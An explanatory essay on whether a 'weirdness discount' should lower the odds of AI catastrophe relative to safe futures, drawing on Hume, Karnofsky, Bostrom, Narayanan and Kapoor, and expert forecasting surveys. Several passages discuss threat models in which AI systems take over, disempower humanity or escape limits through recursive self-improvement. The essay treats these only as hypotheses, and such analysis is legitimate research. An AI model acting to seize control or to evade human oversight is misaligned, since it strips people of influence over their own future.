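# Are Safe Futures with Transformative AI as Unprecedented as Catastrophic Ones?

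## What is a weirdness discount, and which futures are being compared?

Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is unprecedented, and many people give it a low probability for that reason. Lasting human control over machines more capable than humans is also unprecedented. The lack of precedent may therefore count against both outcomes, and it does not obviously make the safe one more likely than extinction.

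A weirdness discount is a reduction in the probability someone gives a claim, made because the claim describes something strange or something that has never happened. For example, a person applies a weirdness discount if they would otherwise put the chance of an event at 20 percent but say 2 percent because it sounds like science fiction.

One example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument against the idea that AI could destroy humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks this argument into numbered premises and marks which ones he stated and which he left implicit. He stated that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The argument also needs the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, which he did not state. Andreessen also objects that such claims are untestable, and that they are self-contradictory because they involve an AI powerful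 enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug could derail it. These objections are not weirdness discounts, because they would be equally strong if the predicted outcome were familiar.

A discount on probability is also different from a decision about how careful to be, since someone can think a disaster improbable and still prepare for it. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Rob Bensinger quotes a 2001 example about a toll bridge. The cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while the cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

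### Two justifications for the discount

One justification for a weirdness discount is that most of the strange claims people meet are false, and anyone who took each of them seriously would have time for little else. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the danger from AI is real, but he agrees that ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually a good idea. He notes that people who dismiss the danger often have earlier panics in mind, such as the population bomb and the Y2K bug. As a counterexample, he gives the French aristocrats of the 1780s, who could not conceive of the republic that was a few years away.

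The other justification is the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in 1979. The reasoning is sound, since a claim that starts at one chance in a thousand needs much stronger evidence to reach even odds than a claim that starts at one in three. But the maxim doesn't help us decide which claims start low. The geologist David Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who had used a similar phrase before Sagan, defined the word as "unexpected" and conceded that what people find unexpected depends on their experience and background.

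Deming calls a claim extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts exactly that claim. Millions of people have watched stones fall, so a stone that hangs in the air would be extraordinary. A flying machine would not be, even to someone who had never seen one, because it has an engine and wings, so watching stones fall gives little evidence against it. This standard seems too strict. Deming discusses an example from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which an urn holds a million balls and only one is black. Drawing the black ball would contradict no observation, but anyone who knows the contents of the urn should still bet heavily against it. Deming answers that scientists never know the contents of the urn. That answer has some force for AI, because nobody knows how many possible futures are safe and how many are catastrophic.

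### The absurdity heuristic

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and early proponent of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity, described the mental shortcut behind the discount, which he called the absurdity heuristic. People who use it judge an event improbable, or impossible, to the extent that it does not look like the sort of thing that happens. The *absurdity heuristic* entry on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays appear, describes it as normally very useful for detecting nonsense.

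Yudkowsky described three circumstances in which the shortcut goes wrong:

- Someone knows the underlying laws and ignores them. A helium balloon rises, and a person who can calculate how fast should trust the calculation over the feeling that objects fall.
- Someone has good abstract evidence, such as the results of a set of studies, and rejects it because the conclusion sounds silly.
- The process itself does not keep the same surface appearance over the period in question. Yudkowsky put the future in this group, since daily life looks very different after fifty years. In 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest faced an accusation of fraud for selling shares on the promise that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic by radio.

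He objected to calling predictions absurd, which he thought had done worse over the last few centuries than saying "I don't know". But he did not conclude that anything can happen. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth century's absurd-sounding events broke the law of conservation of energy.

Whether that complaint is right depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions come true. A common way to grade forecasters is the logarithmic score, which gives them a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question gets a penalty of 0.69 each time. One who always answers "1 percent" gets 0.01 when the event doesn't happen and 4.61 when it does. Their average penalties are equal if about 15 percent of the events happen. If the second forecaster had answered "one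 in a million" instead, about 5 percent would be enough for her to score worse than the first.

Yudkowsky did not measure what share of absurd ideas came true. His examples all succeeded, and a fair test would also have to include all the absurd ideas of 1900 that failed and were forgotten. Quite possibly, far fewer than 15 percent of the absurd ideas of that time came true, in which case discounting them to 1 percent was good practice. The arithmetic still supports a weaker version of his complaint, that a mistaken discount does little harm if it is moderate but a great deal if it is drastic.

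The heuristic is also impossible to avoid entirely. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to a reader who asked whether he had mocked a gigantic Saudi building project just because it seemed absurd. He imagines calculating that the project would cost ten times its budget. That calculation would assume that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but he would then be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. However far he went, he would end on an assumption that he accepted because the alternative seemed absurd.

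Alexander's advice, which he calls mediocre, is to track how often one's predictions come true. If things a person calls 1 percent likely happen a third of the time, that person is stopping too early. This is reasonable advice for elections and building projects, but it helps less with extinction or the lasting control of superhuman machines, because nobody has a track record of predicting them.

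### The outcomes

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. (Nielsen uses the term "artificial superintelligence" and also requires that the systems can act in the physical world.) AI could be transformative without being superhuman, for example if it took over most routine work but still lagged behind the best people in many fields.

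| Outcome | Does transformative AI arrive? | Can people still direct, correct or stop the most capable AI? | Kind of future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a collapse that lasts | Yes | Possibly, up to the disaster | Catastrophic |
| Disempowerment without extinction | Yes | No | Catastrophic |
| Human control | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| AI rule that is good for people | Yes | No | Safe |
| Merger of humans and machines | Yes | Unclear, because the two are hard to tell apart | Safe if humanity survives and fares well |
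| No transformative AI | No | The question does not arise | Ordinary |

The table's categories are broad. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* discusses futures ranging from utopias to dystopias, and many of them would share a row here. The last row is the ordinary future that most people assume by default, although Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that no view of the long run is ordinary.

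Humanity could be safe without being in control, for example if AI systems governed and people flourished. Philosophers who write "survival stories" for humanity also describe more than one way it could survive. So doubting that human control will last is not by itself a reason to expect catastrophe.

Controlling a superintelligent system also doesn't guarantee being safe from it, and Nielsen calls confusing the two the "AI control fallacy." In his main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks such a system for an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. If the system complies, it has done what a human told it to do. Nielsen bases the motive on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits that made several attempts to release sarin gas and other chemical and biological weapons. The virus scenario belongs in the top row of the table. "Human control"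 therefore counts as a kind of safe future only if people keep control and nobody uses it to ruin everyone else.

Nielsen does not think that merging with AI would guarantee a safe future. He expects brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement to make dangerous technologies easier to discover, because they would make people more capable. He also worries that a company or a regulator could use the interfaces to reshape how people think.

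It is hardest to distinguish AI rule that is good for people from disempowerment, which means humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future. People who live well under AI rulers may have lost that influence. In the table, their future counts as safe if the rulers still respond to what people want. Someone who values self-government more than comfort could call the same future catastrophic, and facts about AI would not settle the disagreement.

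Surveys divide possible futures in still other ways. Bensinger cites a 2022 survey that put "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" into a single question. A 2021 survey asked instead whether the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. A comfortable but disappointing future could fit that description without extinction or disempowerment, so an answer to one question is a poor guide to the answer to the other.

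### Three senses of "unprecedented"

"Unprecedented" can mean that an event has never happened, that it is unlike anything that has happened, or that it goes against a regularity people have observed many times. These meanings justify very different discounts.

Almost every event is unprecedented if described in enough detail, so a lack of precedent is by itself weak evidence that something won't happen. For example, nobody has run a marathon one second faster than the world record, but few people would be astonished if somebody did.

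The classic discussion of the stronger senses comes from the philosopher David Hume, who asks in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* when to believe reports of miracles. Hume thinks an Indian prince who had never seen frost "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of it. Frost was not contrary to the prince's experience, since he had never observed water in a cold climate, but it was "not conformable to it" either. Hume adds in a note that the prince could not have predicted freezing from what he knew. Water stays fully liquid down to the freezing point and then turns hard, rather than thickening gradually as it cools, so even a careful person who reasoned from cool days to colder ones would have gone wrong.

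Hume counts a dead man's return to life as a miracle because no one has observed it in any age or country. He treats this uniform experience as a proof against the event, which only a stronger proof could overcome. He doesn't count the sudden death of a seemingly healthy man as a miracle because, though unusual, it has often been observed.

Hume's distinction between frost and miracles is less firm than he wanted. According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), his early critics replied that miracles are no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's. If the prince can say that he never saw water in a cold country, a believer can likewise say that he never saw a grave that God had chosen to open. People have to judge how closely the circumstances must match before past experience applies, and they will often judge in favour of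 what they already believe.

Neither extinction by AI nor lasting human control of superhuman AI has ever happened, and both are unlike anything that has. Everyone is therefore in roughly the prince's position, where it is reasonable to have some doubt but not to be confident in either direction. Neither outcome would break a law of nature, but a looser regularity might still count against one of them. Nielsen observes that people are used to humans ultimately controlling technology and find it hard to believe that this could change. He also mentions that people on the other side like to point to chimpanzees, who would have had good reason to be wary of humans. Discounting an outcome heavily requires a regularity of this kind that fits the case closely, and the fact that the outcome has never happened is not enough.

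### Conditional probability, odds and reference classes

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true, and it can change greatly if the two are swapped. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 999 also test positive. The probability of the disease given a positive test is therefore 99 out of 1,098, or about 9 percent, even though the probability of a positive test given the disease is 99 percent.

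In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, the philosopher Peter Millican (2025) uses a similar test for a much rarer condition, and credits Hume with implicitly spotting the mistake of ignoring how rare something is to begin with. A weirdness discount is an attempt to avoid that mistake when nobody knows the true rarity. With AI, the key assumption is that transformative AI arrives. Someone who gives its arrival a 2 percent chance, and thinks it would end in catastrophe half the time, will put the overall probability of such a catastrophe at 1 percent. That figure is so low because they doubt transformative AI will arrive.

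Odds compare the probabilities of two outcomes by dividing one by the other. If one horse has a 20 percent chance of winning a race and another has 10 percent, the odds between them are 2 to 1. Suppose the favourite, which had the other 70 percent, drops out with a sore leg, and we learn nothing about the other two from this. Their chances rise to about 67 and 33 percent, but the odds between them are still 2 to 1.

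A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency to predict a new case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers. The class might be all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car. No class is the correct one, but for car insurance the choice does not matter much.

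How an event is classified matters more for politics. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, an open question in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often such things happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method fails for extinction by AI, which they call "an event like no other". They reject classes that others have tried, such as the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, because they say these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

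They criticize people who assign probabilities to AI catastrophe. But without past cases of superintelligent AI, we can't count how often people keep control of it any more than how often they lose it. Bensinger, who is far more worried about AI than they are, similarly says that getting good outcomes from a smarter-than-human system is unlike any problem humanity has faced before.

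## Is there an ordinary future without transformative AI to fall back on?

Anyone who lowers the probability of one outcome has to raise that of another. A weirdness discount is easiest to defend when the probability goes to an ordinary future, in which transformative AI does not arrive and change stays within familiar bounds. Predictions of an ordinary future have a good record over short periods. Next year usually looks much like this year, and inventors have often promised machines that came decades late or never. Someone who hears a prediction of AI catastrophe and answers that probably nothing so dramatic will happen is relying on that record.

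The less likely an ordinary future is, the less the record helps. If an ordinary future has only a 20 percent chance, a sceptic must also explain what happens in the other 80 percent of cases.

### Karnofsky's argument that every view is wild

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, begins his 2021 argument with his own view that there is a good chance advanced AI will set off an explosion in productivity by 2100. Soon afterwards, civilisation could send out spacecraft that mine other planets, build robots and computers there, and found settlements that last for billions of years. People, or their digital descendants, would then fill a galaxy that now seems empty.

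Karnofsky calls this view wild because of the place it gives us in history. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and he estimates that settling the galaxy would take at most another 1.4 billion years or so. If he is right, we are among the first of an enormous number of people, and ours is the one star, out of hundreds of billions, whose inhabitants settle the rest of the galaxy. Anyone who claims to live at such a moment sounds deluded, and Karnofsky says this thought kept him sceptical for many years.

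He then considers a "conservative" view, in which the same technologies arrive much later. Perhaps AI has deep limits, and scientists need so many breakthroughs that galactic expansion is 500 years away, five to ten times as long as people have been building computers. Or perhaps progress stalls, civilisations fall and rise again, and the technologies take 100,000 years, ten times the age of civilisation.

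The delay would be invisible on a chart of the galaxy's history. If the chart covered 15 billion years in 1,000 pixels, each pixel would represent 15 million years, and a delay of 100,000 years would take up less than a hundredth of a pixel. Someone who holds the conservative view therefore still believes that we live in a tiny and extraordinarily important fraction of history.

On the "skeptical" view, expansion through the galaxy never happens. Karnofsky lists several possible reasons:

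- Settling other planets may be impossible, even after another 100,000 years of effort.
- People may not want to do it, or may stop one another from doing it.
- Settlements may not survive for billions of years.
- Humanity may destroy itself first.
- Another species may spread through the galaxy before we do, or may already have done so and be hiding.
- We may be living in a dream or a simulation.

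He thinks the sceptic is more likely right than wrong, since he gives these possibilities, together with others he has not thought of, a probability of more than 50 percent. But he finds it wild to be nearly certain that expansion will never happen, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices people will make, the inevitability of extinction, or aliens. He also points out that extinction by AI would not clearly prove the sceptic right, because the AI could itself spread through the galaxy.

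Karnofsky traces the strangeness to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other intelligent life. We see an empty galaxy, yet space travel and computers look feasible. He would not have found it wild to live in a galaxy full of settled planets, or in a world where those technologies looked impossible. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean our species has already taken the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his view a lot, because whatever stopped other species would probably stop us too.

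The argument concerns galactic expansion over enormous periods, so it provides little evidence about this century. Five hundred years is too short to see on Karnofsky's chart, but it is about twenty generations. A person who expects transformative AI in 500 years can also expect this century to be ordinary without contradiction, and Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive now.

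His "more than 50 percent" is also not an estimate of how likely an ordinary future is. Transformative AI could arrive and everyone could still stay on Earth. Several of the sceptical possibilities, such as humanity's self-destruction or hidden aliens, are far from ordinary. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can reject a view of the very long run merely because it is strange, since every rival view is strange too.

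### Bostrom's four families

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) reached a similar conclusion without relying on space travel. He sorted humanity's possible long-run futures into four families.

| Family | What happens | Effect of a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and nothing meaningful replaces it | More likely to have happened, because extinction is permanent |
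| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers again and again | Less likely to have lasted |
| Plateau | Technology stays near its current level, or rises somewhat and then stops | Less likely to have lasted, though it may outlive a cycle of collapses |
| Posthumanity | The human condition changes radically, for example because life expectancy exceeds 500 years | More likely to have happened at some point, though a civilisation could revert |

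An ordinary future that lasted would be a plateau, with technology staying at its current level. Bostrom thinks this is implausible because change would have to stop just after the six fastest generations of change in recorded history. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100.

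In the other kind of plateau, technology improves for a while and then levels off, so something must stop it from improving further. Bostrom considers three possible causes. The first is the laws of physics, but they do not seem to forbid a posthuman condition. The second is technical difficulty, which would only delay progress if engineers could divide the problem into feasible steps. A permanent barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. The third is that humanity might give up technological development, but it would have to do so everywhere and permanently. If it enforced the decision with worldwide surveillance or mind control, those measures might themselves transform the human condition.

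Bostrom thinks a plateau grows less likely with time because civilisation has a chance of leaving it in every period. Suppose the chance is 1 percent per century. The chance that civilisation is still on the plateau is then 99 percent after one century, about 37 percent after 10,000 years, and less than 1 in 20,000 after 100,000 years. A plateau can last indefinitely only if the chance of leaving it falls towards zero quickly enough. His example of such a plateau is a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to keep things as they are, which is not what most people have in mind when they expect life to go on as usual.

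Bostrom and Karnofsky give good reasons to doubt that an ordinary future can last for tens of thousands of years, but the argument implies little about the coming decades. At the invented rate of 1 percent per century, someone who predicted no fundamental change by 2100 would almost certainly be right. Civilisation could also leave the plateau without transformative AI, for instance if biologists learned to stop ageing.

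### AI as normal technology

The best case for expecting the coming decades to be familiar comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will change society through the same slow process, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

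They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and social norms adapt. Methods can improve very quickly, but the later stages move only as fast as people and institutions change.

Electrification is their main precedent. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, productivity statistics still showed no gains from electricity. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

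Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays with AI. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. For example, a sepsis prediction tool built by the company Epic seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had drawn on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

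Some of their evidence is two years old, which is a long time in this field. They cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Radiology has been a test case for longer. Ethan Zuckerman recalls in Prospect that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

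Safety also limits how quickly AI can learn from the world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI by similarly familiar means. Regulators already supervise medical devices, and after automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that control does not require alignment, which means giving AI systems the values and goals that people want them to have. They think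 a system could not escape many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie in laws and institutions.

### Does this view deny that transformative AI will arrive?

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly redescribe transformative AI as something with precedents. They expect that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as the Industrial Revolution led machines to take over most physical ones. AI that did this would be transformative even if it took many decades. They do reject a sudden transformation and the idea of superintelligence, which they call incoherent as people usually conceive it.

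*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests that the future they describe would be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. Mechanisation after that revolution mostly replaced manual or very repetitive work, whereas Narayanan imagines AI taking over most of the decisions Tim Cook made as Apple's chief executive.

The future they describe is therefore a case of human control, not an ordinary future. Someone who applies the weirdness discount by moving probability from catastrophe to a world of normal technology is still predicting that transformative AI arrives slowly and that people control it, and she needs the precedents to apply.

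*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not be the same sort of thing as earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to work out how to rebuild factories around it. An AI system that could plan such changes itself would remove part of that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that drug trials, safety approvals and changes in the law would still be needed. The reply is convincing for medicine and less so for software, where a company can change its methods without asking anyone's permission.

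In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say they do not know what comes after it. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. So they offer no reason to think that a normal period would last, and their view is compatible with Karnofsky's and Bostrom's doubts about permanent stability.

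### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor issued a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies build superhuman AI within a few years. The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

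Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. The framework might still fit a slower route to strong AGI, though they think the end of that route is too far off to foresee or plan for.

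Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that a laboratory could produce strong AGI just by making language models bigger, because strong AGI would need long experience of the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade. In the statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, two to four years later than those they had given that April.

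They also disagree about control, and knowing the exact arrival date would not settle that dispute. Both groups say that alignment remains unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage the effects of AI. *AI 2027* argues that those controls work for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

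They disagree most sharply about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and lead to systems that can overcome the supposed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits outside the systems would remain. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

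They also say there that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. This suggests that someone who cannot decide between the camps should divide their probability between two very different worlds instead of picturing one world halfway between them.

### Forecasts of arrival in late 2026

One place to look for a less partisan view is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and members of the public. It set a high bar for AGI:

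- A commercially available system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

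The dates are conditional, so they make AGI look closer than the panel believes it to be. Multiplying the probability attached to each date by the experts' 80 percent gives a chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate answers. On these figures, AGI more likely than not won't exist in 2050 but is likely to exist by 2100.

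The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. A critic has raised this kind of problem before, in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented the panel to the public. The critic complained that the institute had reported a forecast of the panellists' future opinions as if it were the probability of the event itself, and the institute changed its report.

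Other definitions give very different results. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object that passing exams is weak evidence that AI can replace professional workers.

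The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent.

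The experts behind these averages disagreed a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the total variation in the panel's earlier answers to differences between experts, and the rest to individual experts' uncertainty. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

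The forecasts have since risen. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level for 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel may still have been too cautious on at least one technical measure. The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. The median expert expected the best system to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such benchmarks measure methods, and that the effects on society come much later.

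The probability of an ordinary future depends on how large an effect counts as transformative. If an effect as large as electricity's is enough, the experts' figures imply about a 30 percent chance of an ordinary world in 2040. If the effect must be on the scale of agriculture's, the chance is about 65 percent. A threshold based on the Industrial Revolution would probably fall between the two. So someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 can reasonably base much of that doubt on the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived. That chance supports much less doubt about a catastrophe by 2100, because the median expert gives only a 20 percent chance that the panel will not have recognised AGI by then, and AI could transform the world without meeting the institute's strict definition.

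## What happens to the discount when both futures contain transformative AI?

Doubt that transformative AI will arrive lowers the probabilities of an AI catastrophe and of a safe future with transformative AI by the same proportion, because both require it to arrive. So this doubt doesn't help in judging which of the two is more likely if transformative AI does arrive.

### Why a penalty on arrival cancels

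Let T be the arrival of transformative AI, C a catastrophic future and B a safe one, and suppose for simplicity that every future with transformative AI is one or the other. The odds of catastrophe against safety, given arrival, are:

P(C and T) / P(B and T)

Someone who finds transformative AI hard to believe divides the probability of every future that contains it by some number k. The safe and catastrophic futures both become k times less likely, so the odds between them stay the same, however large k is.

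Suppose someone assigns a probability of 20 percent to catastrophe, 20 percent to a safe future with transformative AI, and 60 percent to no transformative AI. They then decide that people are always predicting revolutions of this kind, so they cut the probability of arrival by a factor of ten. Catastrophe and the safe future fall to 2 percent each, and the chance of no transformative AI rises to 96 percent. The overall risk of catastrophe has fallen tenfold, but the risk if transformative AI arrives is still 50 percent, because it was 20 out of 40 and is now 2 out of 4.

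The result does not depend on the even split. If someone starts with 5 percent for catastrophe and 35 percent for the safe future, their risk of catastrophe given that transformative AI arrives is 12.5 percent, and it stays the same whatever penalty they put on arrival.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for people who change their minds about how likely something is without becoming certain of it. They keep their old conditional probabilities and recompute their other probabilities. In the example, the new risk of catastrophe is the old risk given arrival (50 percent) times the new probability of arrival (4 percent), or 2 percent. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state that the rule applies only if the person judges that the conditional probabilities have not changed.

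That condition can fail. Suppose a treaty bans the most advanced AI research. Transformative AI becomes less likely to arrive, but a laboratory that breaks the treaty may work in secret and take less care, so the risk given arrival could go up. Or suppose AI research turns out to be much harder than people thought. Arrival again becomes less likely, but it may happen slowly enough for people to prepare, so the risk given arrival could go down. In both cases, the doubt about arrival has a cause that also affects what happens afterwards, but the observation that nothing like this has ever happened doesn't provide such a cause.

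### Discounting twice

A person can also change a conditional probability directly. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, call this Adams revision and distinguish it from Jeffrey's rule. Someone who revises this way could leave the chance of arrival at 40 percent and cut the risk given arrival from 50 percent to 5 percent.

| Penalty | Catastrophe | Safe future | No transformative AI | Risk given arrival |
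|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Tenfold on arrival | 2% | 2% | 96% | 50% |
| Tenfold on catastrophe given arrival | 2% | 38% | 60% | 5% |
| Both | 0.2% | 3.8% | 96% | 5% |

Two people can therefore agree that the overall risk is 2 percent for very different reasons. One expects a future without transformative AI and has no view about whether it would go well. The other thinks transformative AI has a good chance of arriving and would very probably go well for people, which is a strong claim about a world nobody has seen.

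Someone who applies both penalties ends up with an overall risk of 0.2 percent, a hundredth of the original figure. This is legitimate if there is a separate reason for each penalty, but not if the only reason for both is that nothing like this has ever happened. The novelty of transformative AI has already lowered the probability that it arrives, and is no longer a reason for doubt once we assume it has arrived. What comes after arrival is also new, but that is as true of the safe future as of the catastrophic one.

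One way to check for the mistake is to imagine reading in a reliable newspaper that transformative AI is here, and to ask which reasons for doubting a catastrophe would still apply. It would still be hard to kill eight billion people on six continents, but one could no longer argue that computers have never transformed the world that much.

People can also discount twice by accident. Suppose someone puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 2 percent, mostly because they doubt that transformative AI will arrive. When a friend asks how likely a catastrophe would be if it did arrive, they say 2 percent again because they have that number in mind. With a 4 percent chance of arrival, this answer implies an overall risk of 0.08 percent, 25 times lower than their original estimate. People also make the reverse mistake when they hear "50 percent if it arrives" and repeat it as "50 percent".

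*Why They Disagree* records a sceptical argument that is open to the same confusion. The argument is that an existential catastrophe is "not imminent or credible" because AI progress is narrow and gradual and true general intelligence may need major breakthroughs. These premises are about the arrival of general intelligence, and they support "not imminent" quite well, but they give no reason to think that people would be safe from it if somebody built it.

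### Sorting discounts by their target

A discount for doubting a claim no longer applies once we assume the claim is true. Assuming that transformative AI arrives therefore removes the discount for doubting its arrival, but people also doubt many other things, and some of those doubts still apply after it arrives.

| Target of the discount | Typical complaint | What happens when we assume arrival |
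|---|---|---|
| Arrival | AI will never change the world that much | It cancels |
| Speed of change | Progress will not leap ahead in a few months | It survives if fast arrival is more dangerous than slow arrival |
| A particular outcome, such as extinction | AI will not kill everyone | It survives if the reason does not apply equally to the safe future |
| The length of an argument | The case for catastrophe has too many steps | It survives for the steps that come after arrival |
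| The people making the prediction | Those who believe this are eccentric | It survives in part, as a reason to ignore their opinion |

When the discount applies to a particular outcome, its effect depends on where the removed probability goes. Suppose the 20 percent probability of catastrophe is split evenly between extinction and disempowerment without extinction. A tenfold penalty on extinction cuts it from 10 percent to 1, which leaves nine percentage points to reassign. If the sceptic thinks that AI systems would not try to take over, the nine points might go to the safe future, and the risk of catastrophe given that transformative AI arrives falls from 50 percent to 27.5. If the sceptic thinks that they would take over but would have no reason to kill everyone, the points go to disempowerment, and that risk stays at 50 percent.

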